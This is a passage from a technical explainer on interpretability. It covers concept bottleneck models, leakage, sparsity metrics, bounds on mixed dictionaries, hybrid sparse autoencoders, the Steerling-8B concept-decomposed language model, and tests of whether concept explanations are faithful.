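Labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of work, so later CBMs automate it. In the label-free CBM (LF-CBM, 2023), a language model generates candidate concepts for each class, and the model is trained on scores from CLIP, which was trained to match images with text. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) instead uses an object detector to find the candidate concepts in the images.

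These models can have thousands of concepts, so Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, because a person can easily check five concepts.

The limit on the number of concepts has to apply during training. Srivastava and colleagues took bird classifiers trained without this limit and kept only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the LF-CBM's decisions and 81–98% of the decisions of two other CBMs. An explanation that lists only such a model's top five concepts therefore leaves out much of what determines its decisions.

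*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the concepts that contribute to each decision. A concept's contribution is its score times its weight. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the fewest concepts that make up 95% of the total contribution, ignoring signs, averaged over images and classes. This measure allows a larger vocabulary. With three classes, an NEC of 5 limits the whole model to 15 concepts, whereas an NCC of 5 permits any number, as long as few of them matter to each decision. Images of the same class may need different concepts, as with a peeled pineapple and a pineapple in a field.

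Their own model, M-CBM, takes its concepts from the network it is meant to explain. They train an SAE on the network's activations and use a multimodal language model to name each latent. The language model also labels which of about 1,000 images contain each concept, and they train a new concept layer on those labels. The table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5.

| Model | Bird species | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
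|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, corrected for leakage | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly |
| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM, larger CLIP network | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

M-CBM loses three to seven percentage points of accuracy when it uses about five named concepts per decision. It has 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. These concepts began as names for the network's own features, so of these models, M-CBM comes closest to a vocabulary that is sparse in both human concepts and the network's features. But its new concept layer learns from a language model's labels, so its concepts may not match the original features.

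DN-CBM, at the bottom of the table, did much better in its original tests. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE on CLIP activations and named each latent after the closest of 20,000 English words. With no limit on the number of concepts, the model scored 72.9% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear probe on the same CLIP network. Their curves of accuracy against sparsity show that the model can use very few concepts per decision with only a small loss of accuracy.

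Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies count. Rao and colleagues count the concepts needed to reach 90% of a class's final score, in which positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose six concepts contribute 5, 4, 3, −3, 2 and −2. The final score is 9, and the first two concepts are enough to reach it. But without their signs the contributions add up to 19, and it takes all six concepts to cover 95% of that. A decision can therefore look sparse on the first count even when many concepts contribute to it with opposite signs.

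Other recent results are harder to compare because the underlying networks differ. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports only 34.6% accuracy on ImageNet with ten active concepts, although that is more than twice its baseline. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), which allows about 30 effective concepts, the unrestricted classifier was the most accurate on every dataset. When that classifier was limited to a similar number of the network's own units, it performed poorly, and several models that used human concepts instead did better.

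Some studies limit the whole vocabulary instead. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), accuracy barely improved beyond 300 concepts, and the number needed did not depend on the number of classes. *AnyBottle* (2026) matched the unrestricted network on most of its six datasets. On three of them, 27 concepts or fewer were enough for 90% of the model's full accuracy. One of the three, Imagenette, has only ten classes, so ten concepts would be enough if each were the name of a class.

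### How a score can carry more than its concept

Because a concept score is a number, it can contain information beyond the concept it is labeled with. Researchers call this leakage, and it can make a CBM accurate for the wrong reason.

Suppose a model has to identify four equally common bird species from one concept, "striped wing". Species A and B have striped wings, and C and D don't. The true label can only narrow the choice to two species, so the best possible accuracy is 50%. But the trained concept layer might give these scores:

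| Species | Striped wing? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | 0.8 |
| C | no | 0.2 |
| D | no | 0.1 |

If we round the scores, every concept prediction is correct. But a final layer that receives the exact scores can identify all four species. The explanation lists only one concept, even though the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 has nothing to do with stripes. In a post-hoc CBM, the score is typically a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation vector, so that difference may combine small contributions from hundreds of native features. The list of concepts is short only because the exact scores carry this additional, dense information.

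Joint training encourages this because extra information in the scores reduces task error. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that an early study found significant leakage under joint training even when the concepts were uncorrelated. Sequential training removes the incentive to add information to the scores, but the final layer can still use any extra information they happen to contain. With independent training, the final layer cannot learn to use the decimals in the scores because it learns only from true concept labels.

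When true concept labels exist, one can measure leakage by comparing a classifier trained on the scores with one trained on the labels. In the example, accuracy falls from 100% with the scores to 50% with the labels. The amount of leakage depends on the data as well as the method. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage on one dataset but showed 92% leakage on CelebA, a set of face photographs.

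*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a remedy called a "minimal" CBM. Each concept must be predictable from its score, as in an ordinary CBM, but the score must also be predictable from the concept. If two birds with striped wings scored 0.9 and 0.8, the difference couldn't be predicted from the concept, so training would push the scores together. Other remedies in Sinha and Zhang's survey give the extra information its own channel beside the concepts.

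### What random words can do

A large enough vocabulary leaks even if its concepts are meaningless. Srivastava and colleagues prove this for a concept layer whose weights are random. Let the network's activation vectors have d dimensions, and let w be the weights of any linear classifier on them. The final layer can combine k random concept scores to imitate that classifier, with an expected squared error of at most

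λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where λ_max is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most. For k ≥ d, the error is zero.

This happens because the final layer can weight the random scores to produce any direction in the span of the k random directions. On average, the projection of w onto this span has a fraction k/d of w's squared length, and the error comes from the part of w outside the span. Once k reaches d, the random directions span the whole space, so the final layer can fully undo the concept layer and the bottleneck restricts nothing.

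This explains why earlier studies found that random words could replace carefully chosen concepts. De Santis and colleagues report that this happens when the vocabulary has more than about half as many concepts as the network has dimensions and the final layer can use all the concepts.

Limiting the number of concepts per class weakens the effect, but more on some tasks than on others. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, random concept layers with an NEC of 5 scored 41% on ImageNet and 18% on Places365, a collection of scenes. On the birds, however, a random layer scored 69%, while the LF-CBM, which uses meaningful concepts, scored 54%. The underlying network had probably already grouped its activation vectors by species, so even random directions could separate many of the groups.

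De Santis and colleagues found a different leak in the original VLG-CBM, which looks for each concept only in images of the classes that a language model proposed it for. If the language model proposes "red beak" for one species, the detector never marks red beaks on any other, so learning the concept amounts to learning the species. VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy with random words in place of its concepts, using one or two words per decision.

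After De Santis and colleagues changed the procedure to look for each concept in all images, its accuracy on the birds fell to 69% at an NCC of 5, from the 76% that Srivastava and colleagues had reported at an NEC of 5. The corrected model did only slightly better with real concepts than with random words. M-CBM did clearly better with its own concepts than with random words when it used three to five per decision, but about as well with either when it used ten or more. Results with ten or more concepts per decision on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that the vocabulary fits the task.

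Even the result with five concepts is partly leakage, since random words still did far better than guessing. M-CBM's 73.7% on birds is only about five points above the random concept layer's 69%, while the gap on ImageNet is about 31 points. This comparison is rough because the two studies count concepts differently, but the gaps differ enough that ImageNet is clearly the better evidence for named concepts.

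### Enough for the task, but perhaps not what the network uses

If a CBM had no leakage and matched an unrestricted network's accuracy, its concepts would be sufficient for the task, but the unrestricted network might still work differently. For example, a bottleneck model could solve modular addition perfectly by adding and carrying digits, but the small transformer described at the start learned a method based on the Fourier transform.

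Two models with similar accuracy can still make different decisions. On ImageNet, the original network is right 76.2% of the time and M-CBM 72.2%, so both could be right on as few as 48% of the images. The true overlap is probably much larger, since M-CBM uses the original network's activations, but we can't calculate it from accuracy alone.

Low accuracy can also mean that the model failed to learn the concepts, even when the vocabulary is adequate. On the birds, the corrected VLG-CBM predicted its own concepts with an average AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.90 for M-CBM (0.5 is chance). For skin lesions, the language model had proposed concepts such as "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show.

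A concept score may also depend on something other than its concept. Sinha and Zhang's survey describes a study in which researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and the CBM still output a value for it. According to the survey, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* traced concept scores back to the image and found that they also depended on the background.

People can change a CBM's decisions by changing which concepts it uses. Rao and colleagues trained one on images in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, with five concepts for each class. The concepts for land birds included "sparrow" and "forest". When the researchers kept only the concepts that named birds, accuracy rose from 71% to 87% for land birds on water and from 58% to 71% for water birds on land, two combinations that were absent from the training images. This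 is direct evidence about how the CBM decides, but not about how an ordinary classifier would use CLIP.

### How much of an activation vector is tied to words?

One way to study an unconstrained network is to try to rebuild its activation vectors from human concepts. In 2024, Bhalla and colleagues did this for CLIP with a method called SpLiCE, which approximates each image's embedding (its final activation vector) as a sparse sum of word directions from a fixed list. This is possible because CLIP represents images and texts in the same space. The approximation error shows how much of the embedding the words leave out, a measure that a bottleneck doesn't provide.

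Anthropic made a similar measurement on its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers computed a direction at each layer for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. To do this, they calculated how a small change in the activation vector would affect the model's tendency to produce that word or fragment, immediately or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. They then rebuilt activation vectors from a few of these directions, using only positive weights.

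In the middle layers, about 25 word directions were typically active at once, meaning that each improved the reconstruction more than a random direction would. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. To get a vector for a concept, the researchers asked the model to tell them about it, recorded the activation vector just before the answer, and subtracted the average vector for 100 other concepts. Sixteen word directions explained a median of 6–7% of the variance of such a vector.

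That small part had a large effect on the model's output. In one test, the model picked an item from a category, such as a sport, without naming it, and the researchers replaced the item's representation with that of another item. Replacing only the part tied to words put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing only the other 93% or so of the vector, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%. When the researchers suppressed the directions tied to words, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning.

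A short description in words can therefore miss most of a vector and still contain what matters for a particular output. The uncertainty principle places little limit on such descriptions, because its angle argument applies only if the shares of squared length kept by the two codes add up to more than 100%. If the words keep 6.5%, the native code must keep more than 93.5% for the limit to apply, and many SAEs do not.

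The 6–7% figure probably understates how much of the vector represents things people can name. Each direction stands for a single word or part of a word, so concepts that take a phrase to express are missing. The directions are also meant for reading words out of the activations, and they can point far away from the patterns that concepts add to the activations. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* likewise treats the space of word directions as an approximation of the space in which the model reasons.

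### What a missing concept costs

If the vocabulary lacks a concept, the effect on accuracy depends on how the missing concept relates to the others. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, derived a formula for this in a simple setting. Concepts have values that follow a joint normal distribution, and the correct answer is yes when a weighted sum of all the concepts plus random noise is positive. The best possible accuracy for a model that knows only some of the concepts is

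**½ + (1/π) arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²)]**

T₁ is the variance that the known concepts contribute to the sum. T₃ is the part of the missing concepts' contribution that the known concepts can predict, and T₄ is the rest. T₂ measures whether the predictable part reinforces or offsets the known concepts' contribution, and is negative when it offsets it. The noise has variance σ².

The formula follows from splitting the sum into two independent parts, the best prediction from the known concepts and a remainder. The model answers correctly when the whole sum has the same sign as the prediction. If both parts have equal variance, this happens 75% of the time.

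In one example, one concept is known and one is missing, T₁ = T₄ = 1, and there is no noise. If the two concepts are unrelated, T₂ and T₃ are zero and the best accuracy is 75%. If they tend to occur together, with T₂ = 0.5 and T₃ = 0.25, the best accuracy rises to 81% because the known concept partly stands in for the missing one. If they tend to exclude each other, T₂ is −0.5 and the best accuracy falls to 65%.

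Parisini and colleagues are most interested in cases where a missing concept contradicts the relationship between known ones, and they call this contradiction frustration. Their example is someone who believes the Earth is flat and expects that moving closer to the North Pole always means moving away from the South Pole. Travelling down into a round Earth shortens the distance to both poles, as they measure it. Depth is the missing concept, and without it the two distances seem inconsistent.

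In 600 simulated datasets, frustration, where missing concepts oppose the relationships between known concepts, made concept bottleneck models (CBMs) less accurate at the task and worse at predicting the known concepts. An unrestricted classifier did about as well whether the missing concepts opposed those relationships or reinforced them, so frustration had not made the task itself harder.

### Similarity weighted by the task

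Parisini and colleagues look for frustration in a real network by comparing the CBM's concept directions with each other and with SAE atoms. Two concepts and an atom are frustrated if their similarities conflict, for instance if both concepts are similar to the atom but opposed to each other.

They measure how similar two directions are by their effect on the task. First they train an unrestricted classifier on the same activations. Then, for inputs where this classifier is unsure, they calculate how its output would change if the activation vector moved slightly in each direction. Two directions are similar if moving along them has similar effects on the output across these inputs. The measure ignores any part of a direction that doesn't affect the output.

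The weighted similarity can be very different from the plain cosine. Suppose the classifier responds only to the first of two numbers. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have a plain cosine of −0.28, which makes them look slightly opposed, but their weighted similarity is 1 because they have the same effect on the output.

Parisini and colleagues tested the measure on two tasks. The first was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the withheld concept was sentiment intensity, which goes with both. The second was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the withheld one.

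Each task had two concept bottleneck models, one trained with two concepts and the other with all three. Frustration between the first two concepts was higher on the weighted measure when the third was missing. The same measure based on plain cosines showed no difference.

The evidence for this result is thin. Both comparisons had a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and came from ten training runs whose data largely overlapped. The researchers chose concept sets they already knew were frustrated, so they have not yet shown that the method can find a missing concept nobody had thought of. The measure also requires a nonlinear classifier. A linear classifier responds to each direction the same way for every input, so all weighted similarities would be 1 or −1 and could never conflict.

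Weighting by the task still matters for the uncertainty principle, which uses plain cosines and so limits descriptions of the whole activation vector. If an explanation only has to account for the output, and the output depends on only r independent directions, the proof applies within those r dimensions. Two orthonormal bases there always have a cross-coherence of at least 1/√r, so the lower bound on the product of the two counts is at most r, however large d is.

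For a linear classifier with C classes, r is at most C − 1, because only the differences between class scores affect the decision. With two classes, such as gulls and terns, r is 1 and the bound allows one human concept and one native feature. This fits the finding that five concepts can be enough to classify an input, while describing its full activation vector takes far more.

Plain cosines can also make two vocabularies look too similar. If a human direction and a native feature have a cosine of 0.9, 19% of the human direction's squared length is still perpendicular to the feature, and the output may depend entirely on that perpendicular part. The weighted bound helps little when an explanation must cover everything a language model might output next. The model chooses among tens of thousands of words, so its output can depend on every dimension of the activation vector, and r can be as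 large as d.

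## Can an explanation avoid the trade-off?

The uncertainty principle applies to two descriptions of the same activation vector, each written in a single fixed vocabulary. An explanation can avoid the trade-off by mixing atoms from both vocabularies. Training can also push the network's features towards human concepts. An explanation can also leave out whatever does not affect the output.

### One description from both vocabularies

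Some vectors have a short description only when it mixes human and native atoms. Suppose the human and native dictionaries are orthonormal bases with d = 4096 and μ = 1/64, and x is a weighted sum of five human atoms and ten native ones, so its mixed description has 15 atoms. By the product bound, writing the human part in native atoms takes at least 820 of them, and adding the native part can cancel at most ten. A purely native description of x therefore takes at least 810 atoms, and by the same reasoning a purely human one takes at least 405.

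The two bases together have 8192 atoms, which give every vector infinitely many exact descriptions. A mixture would explain little if many others were equally short. Elad and Bruckstein show that a short enough mixture has no such rivals, using an argument they take from Donoho and Huo. Suppose x has two different mixed descriptions:

x = Hα + Fβ = Hα′ + Fβ′

Collect the human terms on one side and the native terms on the other:

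H(α − α′) = F(β′ − β)

Both sides are the same vector, written once in human atoms and once in native atoms. This vector is not zero, because then all the weights in the last equation would be zero and the two descriptions would be identical. The sum bound therefore applies, and the two sides have at least 2/μ nonzero weights between them. Each of those weights belongs to an atom that at least one of the mixed descriptions uses, so

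**(atoms in one description) + (atoms in the other) ≥ 2/μ**

If one description of a vector has fewer than 1/μ atoms, every other description of the same vector has more than 1/μ. At μ = 1/64, a mixture of 63 atoms or fewer is therefore the unique shortest description of its vector. For the mixture of 15 atoms, any other description has at least 113. The limit of 1/μ can't be raised, because the train of 64 spikes has two descriptions of exactly 64 atoms, one in spikes and one in waves.

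So the dissimilarity that prevents a vector from having two short descriptions also makes a short mixture unique. This guarantee weakens as the vocabularies become more alike, covering at most nine atoms when μ = 0.1 and three when μ = 0.3. If a concept coincides with a native feature, μ is 1 and the guarantee disappears, because either can replace the other without changing x.

Even when a unique short description exists, there are far too many combinations of atoms to check them all. Elad and Bruckstein prove that solving a much easier problem, minimizing the sum of absolute weights, finds the right mixture if that mixture has fewer than about 0.914/μ atoms. At μ = 1/64, that covers mixtures of up to 58 atoms, compared with 32 in Donoho and Huo's earlier proof.

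The guarantee is much weaker for overcomplete dictionaries. If a weighted sum of n atoms is zero, the other n − 1 atoms must cancel the one with the largest weight, so (n − 1) times the coherence must be at least 1. For the earlier random dictionaries, whose combined coherence is 0.098, n is at least 12. Two different descriptions of one vector then have at least 12 atoms between them, so uniqueness is guaranteed only up to five atoms. Most SAEs have ten times as many active latents. As with the other worst-case bounds, typical mixtures may be unique well beyond five atoms, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

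### Adding human concepts to a sparse autoencoder

A practical reason to mix vocabularies is that an SAE may have no latent for the concept a user cares about. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, examined an SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet pictures. They assigned each latent the concept from a list that best matched its activity. This left 27% of the concepts in one ImageNet-related list, and 45% in another, without a latent. These figures probably overstate how many concepts the SAE lacks, because a concept that comes a close second for many latents still counts as missing.

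Kulkarni and colleagues then replaced part of the SAE. They scored each latent on how well it matched its concept and on how reliably it made a LLaVA model name that concept. They kept the 30,000 latents with the best combined scores and added about 2,200 units for missing concepts. At most five of the new units help to rebuild any one activation vector. With the rebuilt vectors, CLIP classified 73.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, almost as many as with the original SAE (74.1%), though the added concepts came from a list written for ImageNet classes.

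On average, the hybrid's units matched their concepts better than the original latents did (0.244 against 0.154) and steered LLaVA better (0.261 against 0.198). Nearly all of the improvement came from discarding low-scoring latents, since the 30,000 that were kept averaged 0.238 for matching and 0.263 for steering on their own. The new concept units matched their concepts best, averaging 0.323, but their steering average of 0.231 was lower than that of the kept latents.

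The unnamed atoms may still account for most of the reconstruction. When Kulkarni and colleagues switched off the original latents one at a time, those with below-average scores on both measures mattered about four times as much to the reconstruction as those with above-average scores on both. A short mixed description can therefore still leave much of the vector to atoms that nobody can interpret.

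Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, give the human concepts priority. For each concept, their model predicts whether it is present in an image and where. It then rebuilds as much of the activation as it can from those predictions. Only afterwards do 36 "free" units learn to rebuild what is left. If a concept and a free unit could describe the same part of the activation, this order gives the credit to the concept. The split then reflects the training procedure rather than the network, and this is the case in which the uniqueness theorem offers no help. (The theorem would not apply here anyway, because the concept part of the model is nonlinear.)

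Ding and colleagues tested the concept part on photographs of faces, using only facial concepts. In early layers of an image network, the concept part's reconstruction error was 1.40 to 1.47 times as large for the background as for the face. The two errors were about equal for an earlier method that represents concepts as vectors. The concept part therefore captured mostly what its labels describe.

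They also edited the concept scores. When the network had mistaken a man for a woman, they raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to the maximum and fed the rebuilt activations back in, which often corrected the prediction. These scores can therefore influence the decision, but they knew the right answer and chose edits that favoured it, so the test does not show that a weak "beard" score had caused the mistake. Ding and colleagues do not report how much of an activation the free units rebuild, so it is unclear how much of the description is in human terms.

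### How much of a decision bypasses the concepts?

Some concept bottleneck models have a side channel, a set of unlabelled units that send extra information directly to the final decision. This recovers accuracy that an incomplete list of concepts would lose. Unlike leakage, a side channel keeps the extra information separate from the concept scores, so researchers can switch the channel off and see what changes.

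In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) replace the side channel's values with values that do not depend on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predictions that stay the same. A score of 1 means that the side channel never changes a prediction.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores. Even flexible models scored low when adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts (the identity of each digit) fully determine the answer. The models did not need the side channel for this task, but nothing in training discouraged them from using it.

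Debot and Marra then added a penalty for predictions that change when the side channel is turned off. On the CelebA face photographs, a model with a linear final layer reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty moved the model's largest weights from unlabelled units to concepts such as grey hair, so on this task the model could avoid much of the bypass with almost no loss of accuracy.

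Sometimes, however, a simple final layer makes a side channel necessary. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the answer, but no threshold on a weighted sum of them can compute it. A linear layer can solve the task only if the side channel supplies combinations such as "the first but not the second". In the digit task, models with a linear final layer were accurate only when they depended on the side channel. A version that used rules taken from decision trees was nearly perfect in both accuracy and independence from the side channel. So even when a few human concepts are enough for a task, combining them can require a complicated rule, and L0 does not measure the length of that rule.

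The independence score can also be misleadingly high when one answer is common. If 80% of the correct answers are yes, a model that is perfectly accurate with its side channel on but always outputs yes with it off scores 0.8, although its concepts contribute nothing. The score is therefore informative only alongside the model's accuracy with the side channel off.

### Training the network to use human concepts

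Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced for image networks in 2020, was an early attempt to align a network's own features with human concepts. It adds a layer that makes the activations uncorrelated, gives them equal variance, and then rotates them so that examples of each chosen concept activate one particular axis as strongly as possible. The rotation loses no information, and the networks stayed about as accurate as ordinary ones. The direction for each chosen concept then nearly matches one of the network's axes, but most axes still have no label.

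Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) takes this approach much further. Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters. After its last ordinary layer, it splits the activation vector h into three parts:

h = labelled concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The labelled part is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 named concepts. The discovered part is a weighted sum of about 100,000 directions that the model learns without labels. The residual is whatever remains. A linear output layer turns h into a score for every possible next token, so each score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the residual.

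According to Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an automated process tagged millions of documents, merged the tags into the 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text. To check the concepts, Guide Labs showed people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts, without the concept's name. People judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent in 17%. In a second test on 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. The names therefore fit the word lists fairly well, but some of the lists may not correspond to any concept that people have.

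The release announcement reports that the two concept parts supply over 84% of the contribution to the model's token scores. The technical report puts the figure at about 88%. Removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the measure adds the labelled and discovered concepts together:

(|labelled| + |discovered|) / (|labelled| + |discovered| + |residual|)

If the three contributions to a token's score were 1, 7 and 1, the measure would be 89%, although only 11% came from labelled concepts. The measure therefore can't show how much of a prediction comes from labelled concepts. It can also count a large contribution from a concept that doesn't affect the prediction, such as one that adds 5 to every token's score.

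The loss in performance appears to be modest. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison mixes the effect of the concepts with differences in data and design, so Guide Labs also trained many smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data. It concluded that the concepts reduce performance by a small amount that does not change with scale.

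The evidence for large models is less direct. Guide Labs used the same list of concepts for every model size, so the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This put the smallest models with concepts at a disadvantage that shrinks as models grow, which makes it hard to extrapolate the remaining performance gap.

*Steerling-8B*, a forum post that shares its title with the announcement, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts do not cause its decisions. The design largely answers this objection at the output layer, because every score is a sum that includes the concepts' contributions. But the labels could still be wrong. Guide Labs itself gives the example of a "sports" direction that also carries information about gender, so its label would be incomplete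 even though its calculated contribution would be exact.

The objection is stronger for the earlier layers. The split happens only once, just before the output, so the layers that compute h may use different features. An explanation could correctly attribute a word's higher score to "sports" without showing how the network detected that the text was about sports.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* argues for building a decomposition into the model on the grounds that activations can be decomposed in infinitely many ways and no ground truth favours one of them. This settles which directions the output layer adds up. But someone still has to find human descriptions for the 100,000 discovered concepts after training, as with SAE latents.

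### Three features out of a hundred

An explanation of a single output can be short without any change to the network or its vocabulary. Suppose an activation vector contains 100 perpendicular features of equal strength. A linear output layer computes a score for "cat" from them, with these contributions:

| Features | Contribution to the "cat" score |
|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 4 |
| Feature 2 | 3 |
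| Feature 3 | 2 |
| 53 others | 0.1 each |
| 44 others | −0.1 each |

The first three features supply 9 of the total 9.9, or 91%. If people have names for those three, they can explain the score with three concepts. The same features make up only 3% of the vector's squared length, so this explanation would be almost useless for rebuilding the activation. It avoids the uncertainty bound because it describes one number rather than 4096.

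The explanation needs more features as it covers more outputs. If 30 possible outputs each depend mainly on three features, with no overlap, explaining all of them takes 90 of the 100 features.

### Do concept explanations predict what the model does?

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested seven methods that find concepts in a network's activations and assign each concept an importance for each output. To calculate an explanation's prediction for a class, they multiply the strength of each concept in an image by its importance for that class and add up the results. They compare these sums with the network's real scores for every class. They do this only at the final layer, where the network's own calculation is also a weighted sum, so a perfect explanation of this form exists.

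They gave each method five concepts per class on an image classifier for about 100 kinds of object. The table shows how often the explanation and the network agreed on the most likely class, and the share of probability that the explanation assigned to the wrong classes. Results for five of the methods were:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Same top class | Misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|---|
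| SAE | sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | groups of directions | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| ICE | non-negative factors | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | non-negative factors | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| CDISCO | singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 0.932 |

Agreement on the top class is a weak test. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the explanation implies 0.35, both may rank "cat" first while the explanation misplaces 0.6 of the probability. In a control experiment, Kumar and Ahuja kept perfect concept directions but chose their importances at random. The explanations still agreed with the network on the top class 97.5% of the time, but misplaced 0.86 of the probability.

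Part of the problem is that most of the methods find a class's concepts using only pictures of that class. A concept learned from cats, such as "whiskers", can then give arbitrary readings on pictures of aeroplanes, and those readings affect the predicted score for "cat". Using more than five concepts did not always help. Some methods barely improved or got worse, and the SAE improved at first but then fluctuated. HU-MCD and a closely related method improved steadily before levelling off.

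A trivial explanation can also score perfectly on Kumar and Ahuja's measure. The network's own weights for "cat" define a direction, and an explanation with that direction as its only concept predicts the score for "cat" exactly. Its L0 is one, but it is circular because the network uses the same direction to compute the score. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend measuring interpretability separately.

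### Why a correct account of one output can fail elsewhere

In the example with 100 features, the 97 small contributions nearly cancel. Another image might contain only the 53 of those 97 features whose contributions are positive. Those contributions add up to 5.3, but an explanation that lists only the first three features predicts a score of zero. Features that are negligible for one input can therefore determine the output for another.

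An explanation of one output can also fail in a different way when someone intervenes on the network, because removing a feature affects every output it contributes to. Suppose the rival class "dog" has a score of 9, and feature 1 contributes 6 to it. The explanation of the "cat" score correctly predicts that removing feature 1 will lower that score from 9.9 to 5.9. But the removal also lowers the "dog" score to 3, so "cat" wins by 2.9 instead of 0.9. Someone who had only the explanation of the "cat" score would expect "dog" to win, because they wouldn't know that its score also falls.

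Guide Labs found such a side effect in Steerling-8B. Subtracting a concept related to publishing lowered the scores of words such as "Publisher", as intended, but it also raised the scores of unrelated words such as "problem", which the concept had been lowering. Guide Labs fixed this by subtracting only the concept's positive contributions. The original explanation of the publishing words was correct, but it didn't cover the concept's effect on the unrelated words.

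Contributions are harder to define in earlier layers because the steps that follow are nonlinear. Suppose a later unit switches on if either of two features is active. When both are active, removing either one leaves the unit on, but removing both switches it off. No single number for each feature can predict both results.

A failed intervention does not always mean the explanation was wrong, either. Kumar and Ahuja warn that setting a concept to zero may not fully remove it, and may produce an activation unlike any that normally occur in the network. The network can then behave unpredictably for reasons unrelated to the concept. One safeguard is to replace part of the activation with values from a real input. Makelov and colleagues did this when they used activations from real sentences as the standard for their edits to GPT-2 Small. Every change tested this way requires a suitable second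 input, which is easy to find for sentences that follow a template but much harder for ordinary text.
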